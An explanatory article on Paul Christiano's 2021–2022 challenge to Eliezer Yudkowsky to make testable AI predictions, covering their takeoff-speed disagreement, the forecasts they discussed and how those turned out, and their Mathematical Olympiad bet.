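# Christiano's challenge to Yudkowsky to make testable predictions and bets

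## What did Christiano ask of Yudkowsky, and how did Yudkowsky answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano are two of the best-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. Christiano led alignment work on language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, in 2021. Both think advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity, but they disagree about how suddenly it will arrive and how confident anyone can be about it. In 2021, Christiano objected that Yudkowsky kept citing past AI progress in support of his views without having said beforehand what he expected, and challenged him to make predictions and bet on them.

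### Slow and fast takeoff

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI with modest effects to AI far more capable than people. Christiano described his view of it in *Takeoff Speeds*, a February 2018 essay on his blog. He expects AI's usefulness to rise continuously, because developers will be trying to make it useful at every stage. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful system, someone will have built and used a very powerful one. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

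An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year. At the 3–4% a year that Christiano gave as the current rate in 2021, doubling takes around two decades. "Slow takeoff", the usual name for his view, therefore describes an economy growing about five times as fast as it was in 2021, and then speeding up further. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano estimated that going from AI with a large impact to an unrecognizably transformed world would take years rather than decades, with a real chance of it taking months.

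Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff, in which AI can go from limited economic effect to overwhelming power with little warning. The fullest record of his objections to the essay is the chat transcript *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). There he mainly expects world output to grow at about 5% a year until everybody drops dead within seconds. He was happy to argue that output would not double over a four-year period before that happened.

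His first reason was that regulation and bureaucracy already limit how fast the economy grows. It takes a day to design a vaccine and years to get permission to sell it, so he expects a somewhat smarter AI to add little to output until one can bypass the bureaucrats altogether. He also thinks small differences in design can make enormous differences in effect. In a nuclear pile with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999, each generation of neutrons is slightly smaller than the last and the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows out of control. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but nowhere near 10% of the human impact. He granted that there will always be some precursor to point to afterwards, but said it might come two hours before the fatal system.

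Christiano had anticipated the chimpanzee example. He wrote that usefulness could jump with the arrival of humans because evolution had not been selecting for it, whereas engineers will be selecting for it all along. In the chat he made a similar argument about AI that improves itself. If the final system could go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, and that one would have got there first. He expects that at some point AI will double the pace of AI research, then double it again perhaps six months later, then again in three. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the pace of AI research, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of the graph.

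### From the first chat to the June 2022 post

The exchange started on 14 September 2021, when Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the 2018 essay at the request of Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher. Christiano joined that evening, and the two argued until after midnight. They had more chats in the following weeks. In November 2021 MIRI began publishing the transcripts as a series called the MIRI conversations. The two men resumed the argument in the comments under the September transcript, where Christiano made his broadest offer to bet.

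In February 2022 Christiano posted the terms of the one bet they made, on whether an AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best-known statement of his complaint came in June 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He wrote it in response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level, will kill everyone. The bet predates Christiano's response by about four months, so it was not Yudkowsky's reply to it.

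### "Caught flatfooted"

A remark near the end of Yudkowsky's commentary provoked Christiano. Yudkowsky compared the 2018 essay to the arguments of the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated him in 2008 and expected AI to advance piecemeal. Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of person taken in by the essay is the sort who believed Hanson in 2008 and "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". Christiano later said that such remarks, which he considered nonsense, were a large part of why he wanted to bet.

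Each man could fit all three systems into his own picture.

In 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo contained little new AI technology yet still broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Christiano thought the jump was smaller than Yudkowsky claimed and attributed it to money, because individual programmers had written Go programs before a large laboratory took up the problem. He guessed that a graph of playing strength against time or research spending would look unremarkable, but added that he should not get too much credit for a guess made so late. Six days later, in the transcript from Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano again said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He asked whether Yudkowsky had a prediction for how the quality of chess engines looks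 over time, and whether neural networks made a noticeable step in that graph.

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, that could do many tasks from a written instruction or a few examples. It had seemed to Yudkowsky that many abilities appeared at once, with a generality that Hanson's view didn't allow for. Christiano saw a model that improved steadily with size. He thought the interesting claim in GPT-3 was that existing trends would continue where pessimists had expected them to break, and he said the result felt much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's.

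Yudkowsky and Christiano focused on very different things when they discussed AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky said it had shocked the field, even after the first AlphaFold had already done so, because one company knew how to combine many scattered ideas into a working system. Christiano said he had no idea what the system was good for and guessed that its value was fairly small. He would be surprised if a research budget produced something worth far more than the budget, and he did not think that had happened.

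Yudkowsky sometimes counted developments against himself. He said that 2015–2020 had gone even further from Hanson's expectations than he had foreseen, and that he had been wrong in this respect. In the autumn chats published by Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2021), he shared a link on 19 October as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later he brought up EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari video games from very little play, as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI" if the reports were true. He gave both verdicts after the event, whereas Christiano was asking for predictions in advance.

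### The challenge

Christiano first asked a question: if Yudkowsky could say that events would surprise people with Christiano's views, surely he was making some kind of prediction? An hour and a half later in the same chat, Christiano said his strongest point was that anyone who wants to announce that developments proved him right and surprised unreasonable people has to be able to "say something in advance about what you expect to happen".

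Christiano accepted that they might have nothing to bet on, because their real disagreement, about some core of general intelligence that a system either has or lacks, might not make their forecasts differ until very late. He said he could live with that, but then Yudkowsky should not claim credit for predicting well or fault the rival worldview for predicting badly. He repeated this in the November comments, saying that if the two of them turned out to agree about the next five years, Yudkowsky should not come back in five years and say "see how much the world looked like I said?"

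Christiano's reason for wanting the forecasts beforehand also applied to himself. He wrote that he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as machine-learning papers with surprisingly large effects or laboratories failing to invest in making their models bigger, but that he saw more evidence against it. He could not trust his sense, in hindsight, of what Yudkowsky's view would have implied in each case, and a bet would correct for that.

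Christiano offered to bet "on any topic related to AI, science, or technology", left the choice to Yudkowsky, and listed areas where he expected to do better, including test scores, investment, self-driving cars and energy. He proposed that both men publish forecasts with their reasons, let informed readers point out facts they had missed, and then revise, so that the result would not depend on who happened to know some detail. He said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts proved roughly as good as his own where they differed.

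Christiano claimed that his ideas about AGI rested on beliefs that also bore on near-term questions, so those beliefs could be tested now. His "uncharitable read" was that Yudkowsky would concede the near-term questions and ask what they had to do with AGI. If so, Christiano wrote, that was an important asymmetry between them.

As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky wanted to say that the last 20 years had given a lot of evidence for his intuitions and way of thinking. In June 2022 Christiano argued that, if so, Yudkowsky should be able to make systematically better predictions than people without those intuitions. If there are no such predictions, Christiano argued, readers should be "very skeptical" that Yudkowsky got much evidence from those years, or at least someone has to explain why there are none. Christiano renewed his offer to forecast any question Yudkowsky thought relevant, or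 a batch of random ones, on which he expected Yudkowsky to do slightly worse than himself.

Christiano said Yudkowsky could also write out his arguments and answer objections to them, if his confidence came from reasoning and owed little to observation. Similarly, mathematicians can have excellent intuitions about a theorem that come entirely from years of proving similar theorems, and they settle disagreements by the ordinary rules of proof. Christiano would not accept an appeal to intuition based on experience without either forecasts or arguments. He also noted that many of Yudkowsky's predictions apply only from some later point in AI development. In his opinion, this made the track record "impossible to assess" and led Yudkowsky to overrate it in hindsight.

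### Yudkowsky's replies

In September, after Christiano had described what he expected over the next ten years, Yudkowsky replied that his more confident statements were about what happens once AI "starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere and the turbulence subsides". Before that, he expected strange and irregular things but did not claim to know which. For example, he said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, then OpenAI's new programming assistant, stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He was reluctant to bet on Codex at all because, he said, the future is "notoriously hard to predict".

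In November, Yudkowsky gave a second reason why bets were scarce. His story and Christiano's look alike over the next few years. His own is "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", while in Christiano's, smooth growth continues until it ends the world smoothly. He said that both men know the research on good forecasters and are likely to extend straight-line trends for as long as those trends last. He added that they care about different things. Christiano follows the money going into chip companies, a subject in which Yudkowsky had never really tried to become an expert.

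Christiano had also raised a practical difficulty with bets during the September chat. He could win by pointing to an AI-driven boom, which Yudkowsky agreed would look like Christiano's view coming true. But the event that would vindicate Yudkowsky is the end of the world or something shortly before it, so Christiano said they would need some procedure for giving Yudkowsky credit earlier.

Yudkowsky did not see why a remark about other people's surprise obliged him to name a bet. He had compared what Hanson's side predicted with what happened, and thought the gap was obvious. If Christiano thought the next few years were more predictable than Yudkowsky did, Yudkowsky said, then Christiano should publish "Paul's View of the Next Five Years". It would be better if Yudkowsky disagreed with some of it, but even where he didn't, Christiano would get public credit for being right. Yudkowsky thought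 he could do the same in macroeconomics by contradicting popular opinion and being proved right later, whether or not anyone took the other side. He was also trying to write his own account of the next five years, assuming that the world starts to end in 2025, which his model did not rule out, but he had been tired and long pieces take stamina.

Yudkowsky also applied Christiano's standard to GPT-3. He told Christiano that being unsurprised in retrospect is not enough and that a forecaster has "to say it in advance", preferably in public. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who worked on the GPT models at OpenAI and now runs the AI company Anthropic, for predicting the result. He gave similar credit to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, for predicting that he could master Go and then doing it. Yudkowsky claimed that he himself had come out of the debate with Hanson better than Hanson did,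 and that he had seen the importance of AGI early.

Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that the milestones he cares about are hard to define in advance, and he has little interest in the quantities that are easy to define. A commenter writing as Gwern had argued that a language model's average error at predicting text can fall smoothly while the abilities people care about appear abruptly, at points nobody predicted. Yudkowsky said this was part of why he had trouble betting with Christiano. He compared it to trying to predict when humans would land on the moon from a smooth graph of brain size over the last million years.

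### Christiano's answers

Christiano replied that the point about measures seemed "totally bogus". He was willing to forecast jobs done by AI, money paid for AI, or scores on any existing test. If those were the wrong measures, Yudkowsky could propose others, but Christiano was skeptical if he could propose none.

Christiano replied to the request that he simply publish his forecasts by saying that a list of boring forecasts from him alone would not settle much. "Suppose your view is 'crazy stuff happens all the time'", he wrote, while his own view is that it happens rarely. If two surprises out of twenty came true, he could not tell whether to pay more attention to Yudkowsky without knowing what probabilities Yudkowsky had given them. He gave the example of a possible surprise that Yudkowsky puts at 20% and he puts at 5%. If they collect five of these and none happens, Christiano gets a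 point.

If the five events are independent, the arithmetic supports him. Yudkowsky's 20% estimate for each event, which makes the comparison possible, implies about a 33% chance that none of them happens. Christiano's estimates imply about 77%. If none happens, an observer who initially trusted the two men equally should give Christiano 2.4 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. That is a little over one bit of epistemic credit, where each bit doubles the weight on one forecaster relative to the other. If exactly one happens, the weight shifts towards Yudkowsky by a factor of two.

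Christiano offered less about his own predictions. He said he could list some past bets and forecasts, but that it was unclear what to do with them without numbers or a point of comparison. Like Yudkowsky, he had predicted that AI was undervalued and would become more important, and he thought he had been more specific in expecting investment to rise a lot in the short term. These predictions were less specific than a public forecast of what GPT-3 would be able to do.

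Both men knew that frustration had affected the exchange. Yudkowsky ended his September commentary by admitting that he had not written it as calmly as such arguments should be written, saying he was tired and had lost a lot of hope. Christiano called the flatfooted remark "frustrating and condescending", and in the same comment apologized if his own tone was a bit frustrated. Later in the thread he conceded that betting might be a poor use of time and that they might do better to agree to disagree. In that case, he said, it had been particularly bad of him to claim the epistemic high ground. Yudkowsky acknowledged the frustration and put Christiano in "a distinct and more clueful class" than the people who had nodded along with Hanson. They kept looking for a question on which their estimates differed and found one in automated theorem-proving, which led to the Olympiad bet.

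Yudkowsky commented on the June 2022 post. Another reader had mentioned writing a private list of disagreements with *A List of Lethalities*, and Yudkowsky asked why it had stayed private. He wrote that people who disagreed with him should speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions. He did not address the 20 years of evidence or the renewed offer to forecast in that exchange, so his direct answers to the challenge are those he gave in 2021.

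## Which forecasts did they discuss, and how have those turned out?

Christiano and Yudkowsky went through at least eight other subjects before they found a disagreement about theorem-proving. They covered most of them in the September 2021 chat and its comments, and put dates on a few in a chat in early November. They did not bet on any of the eight. Christiano usually offered a figure or at least a direction, while Yudkowsky more often described what would not surprise him. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that they were "still at the level of just drawing images about the future".

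| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky | What anyone can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | Income below $10 million a year at first, then doubling yearly | Unsurprised by stagnation or by a leap | Christiano's figures |
| Nvidia | Falls relative to other AI-exposed companies and loses its markup | No counter-forecast | Christiano's direction, though he set no date |
| AI investment | Trillions of dollars, eventually | "Pretty darn prohibited" on his model | Little: no dates or probabilities |
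| Automated AI research | Gradual, and before any catastrophe | Reluctant to sound definite | Christiano's order of events |
| Romantic chatbots | Technology changes first, social habits second | $1 billion a year before cars that drive freely | Yudkowsky's order of events, loosely |
| Machine translation | Good real-time translation by 2024 | Within reach, no date | Christiano's median guess |
| Self-driving cars | One-third chance that Tesla succeeds by 2024 | No figures | Christiano's probabilities |
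| World growth of 10% in a year | "Very likely" before catastrophe | Hard to achieve, but not ruled out | Nothing yet |

### Coding assistants and Nvidia

Christiano thought Codex was a much better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. He expected its income to start below $10 million a year and double every year. Yudkowsky said he would sooner bet on a jump in income from a lightly regulated product "like Codex or anime waifus", meaning AI girlfriends in the style of Japanese cartoons. He suggested that Christiano could win if the income followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky could win if it looked jumpier. He asked how they would quantify that, but they never worked it out. Each also saw ways that income could be a misleading measure, since competition could hold down earnings from a valuable tool and slow adoption by programmers could hide a jump in what it could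 do.

A product earning $10 million in 2022 and doubling yearly would earn $80 million in 2025. Anthropic announced that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had reached an annual rate of $1 billion in November 2025, six months after general release. OpenAI had withdrawn the original Codex model in 2023, so this compares Christiano's figures with coding assistants in general, but they were still too low by more than a factor of ten. Yudkowsky's hunch was in the right direction, but it doesn't count in his favor because he gave it no probability and had also allowed for five years of stagnation.

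Nvidia designs the graphics chips (GPUs) that most AI developers use. Christiano estimated that it sold them at ten times their cost and thought competitors such as Google would reduce that markup. He said the shares might do well in a general AI boom but would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had already lost this bet once, having moved his Nvidia money over the previous year into other semiconductor companies, which rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He said this made him like the bet even more for the next year. He was happy to compare Nvidia with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips.

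Yudkowsky had no counter-forecast. He said readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, but objected that two stocks make a noisy test and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could decide the result. He also asked what period Christiano had in mind for the markup. Christiano told him that he was welcome to predict the opposite, but that if he didn't, he couldn't say afterwards that reality had proved him right.

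Christiano's forecast failed badly. Between September 2021 and the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price rose about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of goods sold, rose from about 65% in the financial year ending January 2022 to 75% three years later. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had made $65.3 billion in net income on $115.8 billion of quarterly revenue. None of this counts in Yudkowsky's favor under the rule Christiano had just stated.

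### Trillions of dollars and automated research

Christiano described a future in which Google spends hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip production grows so fast that it raises the price of its inputs, and Google and its peers make up 10–20% of the US economy. He estimated spending at the time at roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and development and $100 billion on hardware, and said he was betting on something more like trillions. Most of that spending would be in hope of future profit, though he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions too.

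Yudkowsky called this scenario "pretty darn prohibited" on his model and immediately asked for something earlier that they could bet on. He thought regulators would block most ways of making huge profits from AI, which was also his reason for expecting slow economic growth generally. He could imagine a persuasive chatbot escaping regulation for long enough to attract enormous investment, as Bitcoin had, but he did not expect it.

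Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centers for AI. By late 2026, Nvidia's data-center sales were running at more than $400 billion a year. AI products earn far less; OpenAI's 2025 revenue, for example, was around $13 billion. Investment has moved a long way towards Christiano's scenario, and regulation hasn't stopped it, but revenue in the trillions is still far off. Yudkowsky's remark was too vague to count as a failed forecast. Christiano also said that a jump in total research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would favor Yudkowsky, but spending, though rising quickly, has grown more slowly than that.

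They had more trouble agreeing on what it would mean for AI to automate AI research. Christiano's test was a doubling in the pace of the whole field, human bottlenecks included, so designing one chip faster would not count. When he mentioned AI doing all of the research, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, "hence doesn't happen", but added that he did not want to sound very definite before he understood what the phrase meant. Christiano said he meant gradual automation, beginning well before any catastrophe.

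There is now some evidence for gradual automation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This estimate covers one company and one kind of task, whereas Christiano's threshold was for the entire field, but it is much like the first step he described. It doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who was too cautious to make a firm forecast.

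### Chatbots, translation and cars

In the comments, Yudkowsky said his "sheer impression" was that romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before AI gained "freedom-of-the-road". Christiano asked what that phrase meant and whether it required more than self-driving taxis and trucks. Yudkowsky also said he would not be surprised if such chatbots already earned $1 billion a year in China, so it was unclear whether he was forecasting anything.

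The market-research firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that AI companion apps would take in about $120 million that year. That estimate excludes general chatbots that people use as companions. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was providing more than half a million rides a week. At an assumed $20 a ride, that is about $500 million a year. Yudkowsky's order of events could well turn out to be wrong, but he and Christiano never fixed the terms.

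They made more definite statements about machine translation. Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median guess was that machine translation would be about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He guessed that it would not be part of ordinary video calls, because "the world sucks". In the typical case he imagined, Google was well ahead of its competitors, translation cost about a cent a word, and total revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky agreed that the market would probably not be very profitable, so they had little to bet on. He thought that few people were doing basic research on translation, and that GPT-3 seemed to understand text well enough for far better translation to be within reach.

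Christiano was roughly right about the technology. OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation between English and Italian in May 2024, and Google began adding spoken translation to its video calls a year later. But he underestimated how much the industry would earn. DeepL, a German translation company, raised funds at a $2 billion valuation in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the whole industry earning tens of millions a year.

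Christiano gave a one-third chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024. If it did not, he gave a 10% chance that Waymo would have reached about half of the big US cities. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed a supervising driver, and Waymo was open to the public in only three metropolitan areas. Christiano's forecasts implied a 60% chance that neither would happen (two-thirds times 90%), which is respectable. Yudkowsky asked the questions but gave no probabilities of his own.

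### World growth, and three events from February 2022

Near the end of the September chat, Christiano suggested a forecast about whether the world economy would grow 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this was possible under his model but would be hard to reach without political changes such as freer housing construction. He wanted to exclude growth that was only a recovery from a pandemic. World growth in 2025 was a little over 3%, according to the International Monetary Fund, which does not yet favor either man's view.

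Other people have since written a growth bet that excludes rebounds. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms that five people, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll, agreed to that August. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump does not count. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

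In a comment on Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky named three events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, world output doubling in some four-year period before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion on training one AI model.

Christiano accepted only the growth forecast as a basis for a bet. He didn't expect many programmers ever to earn $10 million. He also didn't expect a $10 trillion training run until after humanity had faced the risk from misaligned AI, and he assumed Yudkowsky agreed that society would eventually spend far more than that on one model. He suggested a lower threshold of $1 billion, which he thought much more likely to be reached than he supposed Yudkowsky did. That could have been a useful bet, but Yudkowsky had not stated a probability. The research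 group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million. That is about half of Christiano's $1 billion threshold and about one 20,000th of $10 trillion.

### EfficientZero

EfficientZero, which Yudkowsky cited in November 2021 as falsifying Christiano's view, reportedly learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. The paper reported average scores 2.7 to 2.8 times those of the best earlier method given the same amount of play. EfficientZero's predecessor, DeepMind's MuZero, had trained on at least 200 million frames but reached higher scores.

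Yudkowsky thought this ratio was a poor measure of the size of the advance. He wanted to know how much more play the older method would have needed to catch up. Gwern guessed about four times as much for the more efficient version of MuZero. Yudkowsky considered this line of research the most important current approach to AGI, and said Christiano's view had to "defy or excuse" a jump in it.

Christiano replied that a fourfold gain was not very surprising here. He roughly estimated that the best methods had improved fourfold two years earlier and twofold the year after. The best method for learning from so little play had been SPR, from a small academic group, rather than MuZero. SPR was better at predicting the game but did not search ahead. EfficientZero combined SPR's kind of prediction with MuZero's search, and Christiano thought an academic in the field would have expected large gains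 from this. He also counted only 8 of the 27 games on which progress was both substantial and clearly faster than before. The result would have surprised him more if DeepMind had already tried hard at the same task and failed. In that case, he might have given a new project of similar size a 10–20% chance of big progress.

Richard Ngo pressed Christiano on why DeepMind had left such an improvement to others, when it had put effort into Atari games and presumably thought that learning from less data mattered for AGI. Christiano answered that learning these particular games in two hours was a poor test of that ability and had almost no economic value. He expected sudden jumps in neglected areas and steadier progress where many people were competing for a lot of money. Yudkowsky replied that the research leading to AGI might be just as neglected and could also produce a large jump. Christiano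 agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected any route to transformative AI to be more crowded than language modeling was in 2021.

Christiano is ahead on that narrower question so far. The most capable systems of 2026 come from language modeling, which has attracted far more money and people since 2021. EfficientZero did not settle anything, because neither man had said beforehand how likely such a jump was. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would be happy to state forecasts in advance, "including e.g. about future ML [machine learning] benchmark results". Yudkowsky answered that he did not know how to find a future event about which Christiano had strong opinions. He said that whenever he tried, he heard that present conditions were too unlike the future Christiano had in mind.

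### Why the searches failed

Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, proposed a way around this in a transcribed discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky. She suggested choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would rise above their trends within two or three years. She offered to find someone to do the legwork.

Yudkowsky doubted that they could agree on the odds or on what counted as a break in a trend. He imagined pointing to a trend that favored his view, such as AI taking less and less time to go from human level to superhuman. Christiano would then bet that the trend would continue, and Yudkowsky would protest, "No that is MY trend, you don't get to follow it". Both thought their views fitted ordinary reality, so they would consult the same data and make similar forecasts. Yudkowsky also expected developers to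 keep improving whatever scores people measured, even if the scores stopped reflecting the ability people cared about. He thought people's impressions of a system's intelligence were harder to game, but also harder to bet on.

Yudkowsky was more interested in questions on which Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Christiano had offered to bet against them on machine learning. Yudkowsky would give Christiano credit for beating them but would not promise to take their side in a bet, so these questions would have tested only Christiano's judgment.

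The two men's different interests were another obstacle. Yudkowsky suggested arguing about the past, where they could check the details. Christiano was wary of letting him choose the examples, because the winner might be whoever knew more about the case.

Another problem with the growth bet was that Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world ended. Christiano suggested paying him once the world looked likely to end before another four years of growth. For example, he might pay if output grew 50% in a year after growing less than 10% the year before. Christiano called this "kind of unsatisfying", because the conditions were somewhat arbitrary and the payment would come right before the world ended.

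### Paying the pessimist first

Yudkowsky had already made a bet about the end of the world that avoided this problem. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100 up front, so Yudkowsky could spend the money before any catastrophe. If unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

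This is essentially a loan. Caplan treated it as a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. If Yudkowsky could have earned 2% a year after inflation, the $200 due in 2030 was worth about $155 to him in 2017, so he would expect to profit only if he thought the chance of the world ending that way was above about 35%.

But Yudkowsky said the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. In a comment under Caplan's post, he wrote that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one of them against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his. He had asked for the bet as a joke about using Caplan's luck to save the world. Yudkowsky later said that Hanson's followers were "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, though he had bet against it himself. He noted that the superforecasters were on his side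 of that bet.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a similar bet that Caplan made with Greg Colbourn in 2026. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030. The bet runs for less than four years, so the same calculation gives a break-even chance of about 46%. The optimist still has to trust the pessimist to repay him, and someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save the money. Paying first also wouldn't have given Christiano the evidence he wanted from a bet with Yudkowsky about whose judgment to trust while there was still time to use it.

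## What was the Mathematical Olympiad bet, and who won it?

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. Two AI systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won. They had staked epistemic credit rather than money.

### The contest and the Grand Challenge

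The IMO is a yearly contest in which school students work alone on six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day for three problems. They must write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. The IMO describes the planned order of difficulty as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so each day's last problem is usually its hardest. Roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. The score needed varies from year to year, but it often takes five complete solutions and sometimes only four.

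The IMO Grand Challenge is a challenge to build an AI that wins gold. The rules proposed in *IMO Grand Challenge* give the AI as much time as a human contestant, with no internet access and no partial credit, but don't otherwise limit its computing power. The AI has to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest.

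### How the bet arose

Theorem-proving came up in November 2021, in the comments under the transcript of the two men's first chat. Christiano initially said that an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away, but Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Yudkowsky found the existing methods a bit weird and suspected that the field needed more investment and a new idea, like the one that made AlphaGo possible.

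A commenter pointed out that the forecasting website Metaculus showed about an 8% chance of the Grand Challenge being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied, "Ha! Okay then", and gave a quick estimate of "at least 16%". He said he would have to look into the subject before he could say how much higher his estimate should be.

Yudkowsky also asked whether a gold medal in 2024 would count against Christiano's view. He could imagine Christiano explaining it away by saying that nobody had spent much on theorem-proving before. Christiano ruled out that excuse by putting the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1% even if developers made all the easy improvements and increased spending by a few orders of magnitude. He soon raised this to perhaps 2%, and put the chance by the end of 2025 at less than 4%.

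Yudkowsky then asked how far ahead Christiano thought he could rule things out. Yudkowsky thought two years was about the limit for most people. He had once asked a group of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. Only one answered. He named a test of whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, and AI passed it the year after the deadline. Christiano said he had no fixed limit. Four years seemed fairly short to him for theorem-proving, because the field had received little investment and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

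Christiano had been at the IMO in 2008 and was working from memory. He then looked through the papers from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would do, and thought gold looked unlikely in four of the ten years, tough but possible in another four, and possible in two. He had underestimated how often four solutions were enough for gold. He said he felt bad about his 4% estimate and deserved to lose some points for it regardless of what happened.

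His final estimates were an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem at any of them. The 4% estimate was closer to his real view, that machines would fail to solve the hardest problems, especially ad hoc ones. Winning gold depended more on luck.

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a system that had solved some formal versions of competition problems. Christiano then posted both forecasts and gave Yudkowsky a last chance to change his. He suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if an AI won gold, and thought that if so, Yudkowsky should state a higher probability beforehand. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as "16% flat".

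### What each man stood to gain

The ratio between the probabilities that the two men gave to the actual outcome determines the credit.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 | About an eighth of a bit to Christiano |

Christiano would have to win about eight such bets to earn as much credit as Yudkowsky would from winning one. This is fair, because both men thought gold was unlikely and neither would learn much if it didn't happen. But it also made the bet a weak test. If 8% was the right probability, Christiano could expect to gain about 0.04 bits. If 16% was right, Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05.

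Christiano had made a similar point in November with eight imaginary bets, each on an event that he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave 12%. If none of the eight happened, Christiano would gain a factor of two. If exactly one happened, Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.5 by Christiano's estimate, though an exact calculation for independent events gives 1.6. Christiano could gain a factor of only 1.09 from a single such bet.

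One commenter thought a full bit was far too much, and said he or she would have given Yudkowsky only about 5% more weight for a win. Another pointed out that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, but the important question was whose model of AI was right. Christiano agreed that readers could reasonably decide not to update much.

Christiano was also uneasy about his side of the bet. He believed that most people working in deep learning would agree with Yudkowsky or give a probability above 16%, though he guessed that most AI academics would side with him. He would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the contrarian forecast.

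### What a gold medal would change

In the February post, Christiano wrote that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He thought gold would be evidence that takeoff depended more on engineering effort and sociological facts than on models gradually getting larger. He would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. He would also take gold as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

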